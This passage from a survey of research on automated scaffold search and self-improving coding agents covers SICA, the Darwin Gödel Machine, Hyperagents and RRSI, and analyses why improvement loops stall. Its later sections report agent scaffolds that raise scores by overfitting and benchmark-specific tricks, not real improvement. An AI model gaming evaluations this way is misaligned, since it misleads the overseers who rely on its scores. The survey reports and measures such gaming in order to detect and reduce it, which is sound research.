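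Those gains are now mainly of historical interest. The winning puzzle agent had GPT-3.5 write several answers, collect criticism of them from different points of view, revise them and combine the best. Brilliantov and colleagues found that recent models benefit little from steps like these.

In the 2024 design, GPT-4 saw an earlier agent's score and any error messages, but nothing else about what happened when it ran. Meta-Harness saves each candidate's code, scores and run transcripts in a folder, which the improving agent can look through with ordinary command-line tools. Testing one candidate can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than the model can take in at once, so the agent has to choose what to open. In a search on terminal tasks, where an agent works through a command line, the improving agent opened a median of 82 files per round, mostly old code and transcripts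 in about equal numbers.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the transcripts matter by running a search for text-classification scaffolds three ways. When the improving agent had only code and scores, its best candidate reached 41.3 per cent on the search tasks. When it also had written summaries of the runs, its best reached 38.7 per cent. With full transcripts, the best reached 56.7 per cent and the median candidate reached 50.0. This is one comparison on one kind of task, but the gap is large and easy to explain. A low score shows that a scaffold is bad at identifying criminal charges, while a transcript can also show which charges the model confused and which examples it was given.

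The final results, each with the model that the search used, vary a good deal:

| Tasks | Frozen model | Simple or starting scaffold | Best other scaffold in the comparison | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.8% | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics, with solved examples to consult | GPT-OSS-20B | 47.6% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| Terminal tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 81.8% | 76.4% |
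| Terminal tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7% | 35.5% | 37.6% |

The classification result is the most convincing because it comes from held-out examples and because the new scaffold used less than a quarter as much prompt text as its best rival. Most of the gain came from one of the three datasets, where the model had to name the criminal charge in a legal case. The new scaffold's accuracy there was 45 per cent, compared with the rival's 29 per cent. On a chemistry dataset, it did slightly worse than the rival.

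The terminal results are weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. They say the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and they checked the scaffolds for answers copied from particular tasks. With Opus 4.6, the gain over the starting scaffold was 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks. The researchers couldn't reproduce the rival's score of 81.8 per cent from its public code, so it may depend on unpublished parts.

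A typical Meta-Harness search tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Other groups can now run such searches as a routine baseline. In *HERO* (2026), a study of program-writing agents, GPT-5 was the improving agent and wrote three candidate scaffolds per round for 4 to 11 rounds, or 12 to 33 per benchmark. The search kept the starting scaffold if no candidate beat it.

People also set up the improving agent's search by choosing the tasks, writing the evaluator and giving the agent a page of instructions about where files go and what it must not touch. Lee and colleagues found that revising these instructions affected the quality of the search more than changing the number of rounds or candidates.

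### The edits that win

The improving agent's log from the Opus 4.6 terminal search shows that sensible ideas often fail. The starting scaffold solved 64.4 per cent of the tasks during the search. In the first two rounds, the agent repaired apparent bugs and rewrote the prompt at the same time, and the score fell to 58.9 and then 57.8 per cent. In the third round, it noticed that both failed scaffolds used the new prompt, which told the target agent to clean up after itself, and concluded that the target had been deleting files it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept two of the repairs, and the score rose to 63.3 per cent. Three more attempts also scored below the starting scaffold.

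In the seventh round, the improving agent kept the existing logic and added a command that runs before the target's first move. The command lists the working folder, the installed programming languages, the package managers and the available memory. It takes roughly 80 lines of code and saves the target two to four turns of exploring. The resulting version was the best candidate of the search. The benefit showed on 7 of the 89 tasks, mostly ones that needed specialised software.

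An edit like this fits the claim in *SIA* that scaffold edits are mostly software hygiene and seldom add reasoning about the subject of a task. The paper, from the company Hexo Labs, gives no count of edits to support the claim. Shah and Kathrotia's review gives it some support. Searches by the systems it covers found ways to break out of repeated commands, tools that edit a file by line number, and checks on whether a click on the screen had any effect, none of which teaches the model anything about a task's subject.

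The company's own experiments fit this pattern less well. *SIA* reports scaffold-only searches in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the scaffold of an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy at identifying criminal charges in Chinese court cases rose from 13.5 to 50.0 per cent. The starting accuracy was low because the initial scaffold was a first draft by another language model. However, the rise came mainly from a conventional statistical classifier that the improving agent built, rather than from better parsing. The classifier learned which short sequences of characters go with which charge, presumably from the benchmark's 5,332 labelled training cases. The resulting scaffold contained knowledge of the subject that the frozen model either lacked or couldn't apply.

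The winning classification scaffold in Meta-Harness left the reasoning to the model but gave it much better material to work with. Before the model answered, the scaffold listed every possible label, showed the most relevant example of each, and then placed similar examples with different labels side by side. The mathematics scaffold sorted problems into four types and looked up solved examples differently for each. The puzzle agent shows that searches in 2024 were also finding new ways to organise a weak model's reasoning.

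Scaffold edits seem to seldom add new reasoning, though "mostly hygiene" is too narrow a description of them. In the *SIA* experiments, scaffold edits alone made a piece of GPU code only 1.14 times as fast, while combining them with model training made it about 14 times as fast. On a task to clean up measurements of gene activity, the scaffold search adjusted the settings of a published method until it matched that method's best previous result. The search never tried rounding the estimated counts to whole numbers, which the model did after training, in two lines of code. A scaffold could easily have included those two lines, so the obstacle was the improving agent's choice of edits.

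Kim and colleagues tested the claim in a different way. They reran Meta-Harness with the newer Claude Opus 5 as the improving agent and asked whether the new scaffolds solved additional tasks or solved the same tasks more often. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If $n$ recorded attempts at a task include $c$ successes, the estimate for that task is

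$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

the chance that $k$ of those attempts, drawn at random, include a success. A scaffold that only makes an agent more reliable raises pass@1 but does little for pass@k when $k$ is large.

This is close to what happened on criminal charges. The new scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a single attempt by 25 points. With 64 attempts per case, the model solved 53 of 100 cases at least once using the old scaffold and 56 using the new one. The new scaffold also put it 16 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts the larger model solved more cases, at 60.

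Tasks where the agent can look things up or take actions left more room for real extensions. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold's second search just restated the question, and it never found the right document in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the name that the first search had turned up, found the document in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. The model was already able to answer the question, but it needed the scaffold to find the right document.

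Scores on the hard questions in the same benchmark improved less. After 128 attempts, the old scaffold had solved 70.7 per cent of them, and the new ones between 70.7 and 73.2 per cent. A model with four times as many weights solved 78.0 per cent with the old scaffold. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more emphasis on hard questions, the agent answered them correctly more often on a single attempt, but it still solved 73.2 per cent after 128 attempts. The gains were larger on hard tasks in simulated phone and web applications, where the share solved rose from 82.5 per cent to between 88.9 and 92.1 per cent. Giving the same model more time to think matched the 92.1 per cent.

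### Testing an agent's skill at improving others

All these studies measure how much a target agent improved. To measure how good a particular model is at improving agents, an evaluator needs a standard target and a standard task. METR's improve_agent tasks were an early attempt at this. The improving agent had to run a target agent, find out why it failed, and write and test a fix, repeating this if necessary. The target's job was simple, such as counting the files in a folder that were about machine learning, and METR scored the improving agent on a coarse scale. METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, includes a harder version, in which the agent must write a scaffold that gets GPT-3.5 to solve competitive programming problems in Rust.

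In 2024, a group of research fellows proposed Auto-Enhance, a benchmark meant to use harder targets and finer scores. An improving agent would receive a target agent and an existing benchmark, and its score would be how much the target's result improved. The target could be weaker than the improving agent or a copy of it. The group planned to use benchmarks in software repair, machine learning experiments and resistance to prompt injection, which is hostile text meant to override an agent's instructions. In another task, the improving agent would remove hazardous knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities.

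The proposal included one pilot. GPT-4o, in a simple loop with a command line and a Python interpreter, had to improve a target built on mt0-large, a model with about one billion weights. The target classified abstracts of research papers by whether they were about the safety of very advanced AI. It scored 0 and 24 per cent with two prompts written by people, and 40 and 44 per cent with two written by GPT-4o. The researchers had told GPT-4o which function to change and which script would test the result.

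This is weak evidence of skill at improving agents, because GPT-4o edited only a prompt and didn't have to find the part that needed changing. Even with the best prompt, the target did worse than an agent that always named the more common of the two classes, which would get at least 50 per cent. A score of 0 on a two-way choice suggests that the target's answers weren't in a format the scorer could recognise. If so, much of the gain probably came from getting a small model to answer in the right format. The group promised fuller results within weeks, but the proposal contains only the pilot.

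Newer work shows that the improving agent's own ability matters, but does not measure the effect well. STOP worked with GPT-4 and mostly failed with GPT-3.5. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026, but they tried just one of those agents as the improver and left a comparison to later research. PostTrainBench compares agents on a common task, but that task is training a small model, which is a different skill.

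An agent that improves other agents should also produce larger gains than spending the same money on more attempts. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues as finding that automatic scaffold search doesn't consistently do this once the cost of the search counts towards the budget. The paper's own method compares each scaffold only with the version before it, which makes the search cheaper because each round needs one new run and one comparison. On 30 invented research tasks, agents with these scaffolds won more comparisons than the same models did at higher effort settings. However, language models judged the comparisons, and a model's preference is weaker evidence than test results.

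A search is worth its compute only if people use the result often enough. The question-answering search used 12,000 attempts, enough for one extra try at each of 12,000 real questions. A user with 300 questions would do better to skip the search and use a fraction of those attempts for retries, provided there is some way to recognise a correct answer. For a company that answers a million questions a month, the search would add little to the compute it already uses.

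## Agents that rewrite themselves and their way of improving

When a coding agent edits its own scaffold, becoming better at coding may also make it better at the next edit. For example, an agent that can only overwrite whole files might write a tool that changes single lines, then use it on both the test tasks and its own code.

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is getting better at improving itself. Any search that keeps trying edits and saves the best result will tend to score higher over time, even if the agent writing the edits never improves. To test for this, researchers can run the same search twice, with the same starting agent, test tasks and number of rounds. Each new agent edits its own code in one run, while the original agent writes every edit in the other. If the self-editing run scores higher, earlier improvements probably helped to produce later ones. *Darwin Gödel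 Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment for coding agents, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports it for other kinds of task.

Improvements compound only if each improvement in an agent's editing makes the next gain larger or quicker to find. A win in this control is not enough to show that, because an agent might fix its editing tool once, write somewhat better edits from then on, and never get better at editing again.

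### SICA

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that both attempts coding tasks and improves its own code. The initial agent can open and overwrite files, run shell commands and hand parts of a job to subagents. A separate language model checks the run about every 30 seconds and can message the agent, or cancel the work if the agent seems stuck. In each round, the best agent so far reads the archive of earlier versions and their results, picks one improvement and programs it. The new version then attempts the test tasks.

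"Best" takes speed and cost into account. If an agent scores $p$ on a task (between 0 and 1), spends $c$ dollars and takes $t$ seconds, its utility is

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{300}\right)\right).$$

SICA stops any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves its utility score. An agent that solves a task in 120 seconds for 2 dollars scores 0.85. An agent that gives up immediately and spends nothing scores 0.5, about the same as one that solves the task just within the time and cost limits.

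The main run used mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. On a fixed sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17 per cent to a high of 53 per cent in round 14. The starting score was low for that model, partly because of the five-minute limit, according to Robeyns and colleagues. Much of the early gain came from quicker file editing. In round 9, the agent added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name.

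The gains on SWE-bench didn't speed up. New highs came in rounds 3, 4, 9 and 14, and added 5, 16, 9 and 6 points. This is only weak evidence against compounding, since the remaining tasks were probably harder and the scores were noisy. For example, round 13 scored 27 per cent, while the rounds on either side scored 44 and 53.

The rise isn't evidence for compounding either, because SICA's experiments had no comparison run with a fixed editor. Robeyns and colleagues did notice that early ideas shaped later ones. When the first suggestions were poor, such as a fixation on caching open files, later ones were often variations on them, so an early mistake can make later edits worse.

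### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine also lets a coding agent rewrite itself, but it doesn't always build on the best version so far. It begins with one simple agent that can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from the archive of agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement in the form of a request to a programmer.
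3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 test tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 and ranks among the top two attempts another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

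The rule for choosing a parent favours agents that score well and agents that have few children. For agent $i$ with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children (new versions that can still edit code), the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

and the chance of selection is the agent's share of the total weight. Suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 50 per cent and has four children, one that scores 40 per cent and has none, and one that scores 20 per cent and has none. Their weights are about 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the search picks them about 24, 65 and 11 per cent of the time.

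Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used at most 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the agents attempted the tasks with the cheaper o3-mini. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark. The whole-benchmark result is the better estimate, because the search selected the best agent by its score on those 50 tasks.

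The successful edits were fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers and to replace a chosen piece of text. It also began to try a task several times, taking earlier attempts into account, and to have a language model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, search tasks |
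|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Search always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Search keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The control for compounding was a run in which the starting agent wrote every edit. It reached 39.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points compared with the full system's 30, even though its editor never improved. Its progress tapered off early, though, while the full system kept finding better agents, which suggests that the improved agents were better at editing.

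They may have been better mainly because they broke their own code less often. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in the control. Over 80 rounds, that gave the full system about 41 usable agents to choose from instead of 26. This is a real improvement in the ability to improve, but it can't go on for long, because the share of working agents can't rise above 100 per cent.

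The comparison has other weaknesses. The control cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. With the same budget it could have run longer, although its early slowdown suggests this might not have helped much. The full system's SWE-bench result also comes from a single run. The Polyglot result is more reliable, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the control's 28.0 per cent.

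The version that always edited the top scorer is close to SICA's method. It let agents improve themselves, but did no better on SWE-bench than the control, which used a fixed editor and varied which agents it edited. If these single runs are representative, self-editing helped only when the search could also build on weaker agents.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents on the assumption that high-scoring agents are good ones to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argued that this assumption often fails. A high-scoring agent may rely on tricks that make its code hard to extend, while a lower-scoring one may have a clean design that its descendants can build on.

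Their alternative takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants. The system judges an agent by what Ren and colleagues call clade-level metaproductivity, a measure of how well the agent's whole line of descent does. Let $C(a)$ be the clade of agent $a$, including $a$ itself. The search estimates the measure by pooling the test results of everything in the clade:

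$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by all agents in } C(a)}{\text{tasks attempted by all agents in } C(a)}.$$

Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks, and its three children solve 30, 35 and 30. Agent B solves only 40, but its children solve 45, 50 and 55. A scores higher than B, but A's clade (A and its children) solved 36 per cent of its tasks, compared with 47.5 per cent for B's clade. A search guided by the clade measure would put more effort into B's clade. The measure adds little information about a new agent, whose clade contains only itself.

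The records of the Darwin Gödel Machine give the argument some support. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of its best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that continued only from the top scorer would probably have abandoned that lineage.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a related measure when they had to pick agents that were good at producing better ones. For an agent $a$ with score $s_a$ and a set of descendants $D(a)$, they calculated

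$$G(a) = \frac{1}{|D(a)|} \sum_{b \in D(a)} (s_b - s_a)\, 0.6^{\,d(a,b)},$$

where $d(a,b)$ is the number of generations between $a$ and $b$. The factor of 0.6 gives less credit for gains that took many further edits. Unlike the pooled rate, this measure counts only improvement over the agent itself, so a strong agent whose descendants merely match it gets 0.

### Hyperagents

A coding agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself, but this doesn't hold for other work. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that could learn to write better poetry without learning anything about changing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a part that never improves, because no agent can change the instructions o1 follows to analyse a failure, which the researchers wrote.

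A hyperagent is a single program that contains both a target agent and an improving agent, and the improving agent may rewrite either one. Both start simple. The target agent calls the model once and returns the answer. The improving agent gets a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code in a certain folder. It can also see where earlier results are and how many rounds remain. The model, the tasks and the evaluator stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

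On Polyglot, 80 rounds with the same models as before raised the score on the whole benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, the median of five runs. This 18-point gain was about the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 16 or 17, though from a lower start. The editable procedure therefore matched one that people had designed for coding.

The researchers then chose two tasks where skill at the task need not bring skill at editing. In paper review, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search used walking as its task, and the final test asked for a reward that would get the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives medians over five runs of 100 rounds:

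| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original improving agent writes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten for the task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

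The hyperagents did significantly better on both tasks than the control, which had a fixed improving agent. In robot reward design, they usually found rewards that made the robot jump. The existing design rewarded height directly, so the robot just stood as tall as it could.

In paper review, the hyperagents' score rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the format the scorer expected, and Zhang and colleagues say that part of the early gain came from fixing this. The existing reviewer's score of 0.630 is a better comparison than zero, and it lies within the hyperagents' confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750.

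The control's score of 0.0 also shows how weak the original improving agent was. In a typical run, it had 100 rounds and still didn't get the answers into the right format. By beating the control, the system showed that it had turned a nearly useless editor into a useful one. A comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine, using instructions that people had adapted to each task, suggests how good that editor became. The hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. Roughly matching a procedure that people had adapted is impressive for a system that started from one sentence, but it is still some way from an improvement process that accelerates.

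### Taking an improvement procedure to a new task

The scores so far depend on both the quality of the editor and the quality of the agent it was editing. Late in a run, an excellent editor may achieve little because the agent has hardly any room left to improve. A fairer test gives different editors the same agent to edit.

Zhang and colleagues built such a test. They froze an improving agent $I$ so that it could no longer change itself, and gave it $k$ attempts to improve a target agent $A_0$. If these attempts produce the agents $A_1, \ldots, A_k$, with scores $s(A_1), \ldots, s(A_k)$, the editor's result is

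$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{1 \le j \le k} s(A_j) - s(A_0).$$

In practice, they picked the best agent on one set of tasks and measured its gain on another.

Hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot reward design were then set to work on grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each agent chose one of four grades for a solution, and its score was the share of its grades that matched an expert's. After 50 rounds, the median gain was 0.0 for the original improving agent and 0.630 for the experienced hyperagents. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine runs with rewritten instructions gained nothing, although that system's hand-written analysis step may have been a poor fit for grading.

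An experienced hyperagent brings along both its editor and its old target agent, and the target might have contained something useful for grading. To check, the researchers moved one part at a time:

| What they moved to the new task | Gains in five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Target agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Improving agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
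| Both parts | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improving agent. This is the clearest evidence in these papers that an agent can learn something general about how to improve agents.

The system seems to have learned to keep good records. One hyperagent wrote a program that logged every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were getting better. It also kept notes, in which it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should combine the two. It later noted that the edit in round 65 had overcorrected, so that the reviewer accepted 94 per cent of papers.

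These habits could help with almost any task, but the size of the gain again depends on starting with agents that didn't work. All the grading agents began at zero, either because their answers were in the wrong format or because the agents came from a different task. One run that moved only the target agent reached 0.56, so the score may jump to around that level once the scorer can parse the answers. The experienced editors may have succeeded largely by finding and fixing this problem. When the researchers started from a working human-designed grader instead, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 0.561 to 0.601.

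Another experiment gives more direct evidence on whether improvements compound. The researchers let the improving agents keep changing themselves during 200 rounds of work on grading. Runs that started from experienced hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experienced agents started ahead, and the others had roughly caught up by the end. If improvements had compounded strongly, the lead should have grown, unless both groups were close to the highest score the model could reach.

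*Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. The frozen-editor test compares editors at only two stages, before and after their earlier experience. To detect acceleration, researchers would need to have editors from many stages of a run work on the same target, and check whether the gap between consecutive stages keeps growing.

### Learning from earlier improvements

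Work from the second half of 2026 adds more ways for an agent to change how it improves. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) uses one frozen model at three levels. At the lowest level, the model plays text-based games with a scaffold. At the middle level, it rewrites the scaffold, and at the top level, it rewrites the strategy for choosing and testing those rewrites. The code that runs the top level can't change.

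With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, progress rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, and by 15.0 on MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. Progress didn't improve on the full game NetHack, which was beyond the model's ability. These figures compare the final scaffold with the first one, so they can't show how much the editable strategy contributed.

*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test of compounding. Its system works through a series of office, professional or legal tasks. For each task, an editor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, proposes one general change to the scaffold and one specific to the task's field. The system tries both, compares what the agent did with and without them, and combines the changes that seem to have helped. It then saves the adopted scaffold in a library, along with any lessons that the trials support. The next task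 starts from the original scaffold, but the editor can consult the library.

A single step of this process improved scores by up to 11.5 points on WorkBuddy-Bench, a benchmark of office-style work. That gain mostly reflects the extra effort spent on each task. In a more relevant experiment, Xu and colleagues varied how much the editor had explored on earlier tasks. They found that libraries from more thorough exploration led to better edits later, even when the editor couldn't run extra trials on the new task. A library from another benchmark of professional work also helped on WorkBuddy-Bench.

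Restarting from the original scaffold makes this a better test than a rising score, because a later task can't automatically benefit from all the earlier edits. However, the library contains working scaffolds as well as lessons, and the editor may copy parts of them. Some of the benefit could come from reusing good components rather than from greater skill at designing new ones. An experiment that gave the editor only the lessons, much as *Hyperagents* moved only the improving agent, would help separate reuse from design skill. The comparison between libraries also shows that more experience helps, but not whether the editor learns as much from the hundredth task as from the tenth.

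## Why improvement loops stall or mislead

None of the runs described so far clearly sped up, and several levelled off early. Some gains shrink or vanish when researchers try the new scaffold on other tasks. The causes include luck, scaffolds that fit only the test tasks, the limits of the frozen model, and scores that an agent can raise without improving in the intended way. A loop can also make an agent less safe while its task scores rise.

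### Luck among many candidates

Suppose a loop tests each candidate scaffold once on 50 tasks, and every candidate has a true success rate of 40 per cent. If each task is an independent 40 per cent chance, the standard error of a measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50}} \approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 points. Now suppose the improving agent writes 20 candidates whose edits change nothing. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will seem to solve about 53 per cent of the tasks. The loop records a gain of 13 points for a scaffold that is no better than before.

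Real candidates do differ, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain, on average:

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K + E[c].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.87 for 20 candidates), and $c$ is an error that all the candidates share. If the true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 7 points, $h^2$ is one half and $\sigma$ is about 10 points. The winner then scores about 18 points above the average candidate, and about 9 of those points are real. Choosing the winner on fresh tasks makes $E[c]$ zero but leaves the other term, which comes from picking the highest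 of several noisy measurements.

A rule that accepts any edit with a higher score lets some harmful edits through. If an edit lowers the true success rate by 7 points and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 7 points, the edit passes about 16 per cent of the time. When it passes, it looks nearly 4 points better on average.

Robeyns and colleagues also tested each of SICA's 16 versions on 50 competitive programming questions. The first version scored 65 per cent, and the scores ranged from 54 to 71 per cent. With 50 questions, chance alone could produce a range that wide, so the differences may be mostly noise.

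The simplest remedy is to run more tests, but halving the noise takes four times as many. Retesting the winner on new tasks takes only one more evaluation and gives an unbiased estimate of its gain, though it doesn't help the loop choose a better winner. Self-Harness requires each edit to hold up on two sets of tasks. This cuts the chance that a useless edit passes from about a half to about a quarter if the two results are independent, but it also rejects some real improvements.

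Another option is to measure the noise before the search. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested the unchanged starting scaffold and gave later candidates little or no credit for gains within the variation between those runs. On 89 terminal tasks, each attempted twice, the threshold was 3 successes out of 178, or 1.7 points. It was that low partly because an agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so its score varies less than in the example above. The method requires a few extra evaluations and may discard small improvements. Because the threshold is based on the gap between two runs of the same scaffold, the luckiest of several dozen candidates can still exceed it.

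### Fitting the test tasks

More runs reduce noise, but they don't help if a scaffold has overfitted to the search tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the winner and 34 for the final test. Three models averaged 63.2 per cent on the final test with either the starting scaffold or the new one. The search ran for only five rounds with one attempt per task, so a longer one might have done better.

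Wang and colleagues also compared scaffold search with spending the same budget on retries, across all 89 tasks. When the agents had no access to the tests, making five attempts and letting the model pick the best raised the average from 68.2 to 72.3 per cent, while the average was 67.4 per cent with scaffold search.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure how much of a search's gain comes from overfitting. They ran 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark, and 21 showed a statistically significant gain on the search tasks. For each of these, they built two more versions for comparison. One was the starting scaffold with as much computing per task as the new scaffold used, and the other was the new scaffold with any benchmark-specific tricks disabled. If $S$ is the score, the gain splits into

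$$\underbrace{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{tricks off}}}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{start, more compute}} - S_{\text{start}}}_{\text{extra compute}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{tricks off}} - S_{\text{start, more compute}}}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

On average, overfitting accounted for 54 per cent of the gain and extra compute for 14 per cent. The remaining third is an upper limit on real improvement, because some tricks may have gone undetected. On SWE-bench Verified, the remainder made up most of the gain, but two of the new scaffolds did worse than the starting scaffold on held-out tasks, despite having no detected overfitting or extra compute. An AI agent did most of the work of finding tricks and people reviewed it, so the shares also depend on their judgement of what counts as a trick.

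The usual safeguard is to choose the winner on a separate set of tasks. When Ding and colleagues tested this in 16 searches, the final score rose in 10 and fell in 6. The safeguard also requires extra evaluations and leaves fewer tasks for the search.

RRSI puts limits on the search itself. Early on, a candidate may combine three or four separate edits, and by the end only one. In round $t$ of $T$, the limit is

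$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min})\,\frac{1 + \cos(\pi t/T)}{2},$$

converted to a whole number. With a maximum of 4 and a minimum of 1, the limit is two or three edits halfway through. A candidate with dozens of changes could fit many accidents of the last round's results, and nobody could tell which change had helped. The improving agent also sees a history of earlier edits and their effects, so it has less reason to retry ideas that failed.

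The loop then checks whether each candidate's gain justifies the extra tokens it uses. On the terminal tasks, a candidate whose gain exceeds the noise may use 10 per cent more tokens than the current scaffold, plus 25 per cent for each additional success. In the first round, one candidate added a check before finishing and advice on waiting for long jobs. It used 130 per cent more tokens but passed because it gained seven successes. A similar candidate used 26 per cent more tokens and gained three successes, which was within the noise, so the loop rejected it.

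Pruning removes parts of the scaffold that have stopped helping. The loop tracks how edits to each type of component, such as memory or tools, affect the score. If no edit to a component has raised the score in the last four or five rounds, the loop prompts the improving agent to remove what it added there. The rule is lenient because a single lucky result can keep a useless component in place.

Xia and colleagues developed scaffolds on one benchmark in each of three fields, then ran them unchanged on five outside benchmarks. On the terminal tasks used in the search, the score rose by 14.1 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 6.0 with Claude Opus 4.8. On the outside benchmarks, the gains with Opus ranged from 1.8 points for software repair to 4.7 on JobBench, a set of professional tasks. A separate experiment removed groups of rules from a search on legal tasks:

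| Version | Tasks used in the search | Average of three outside benchmarks | Million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Search without RRSI's rules | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI without the rules on proposing edits | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| RRSI without the rules on accepting edits | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The full method had the smallest gain on the search tasks and the largest elsewhere. A second search with the same settings reached 43.7 on the outside benchmarks, so the result doesn't seem to be luck. Language models graded the legal tasks and the three outside benchmarks in the table, but scores also rose on engineering tasks graded by simulation. The experiment removed rules in groups, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

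RRSI's scaffold used 55 per cent more tokens than the starting scaffold, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the extra compute produced part of the gain. Extra compute can't explain the advantage over the unrestricted search, which used even more tokens. The method accepted only 4 of 32 candidates in this search. The accepted edits made the agent check its files before finishing, for example to see whether a value from the source documents was missing. Another search method added about 8,500 words of instructions, including 1,000 on marking up documents, and its scaffold scored 1.7 points below the starting one on the outside benchmarks.

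### The ceiling set by a frozen model

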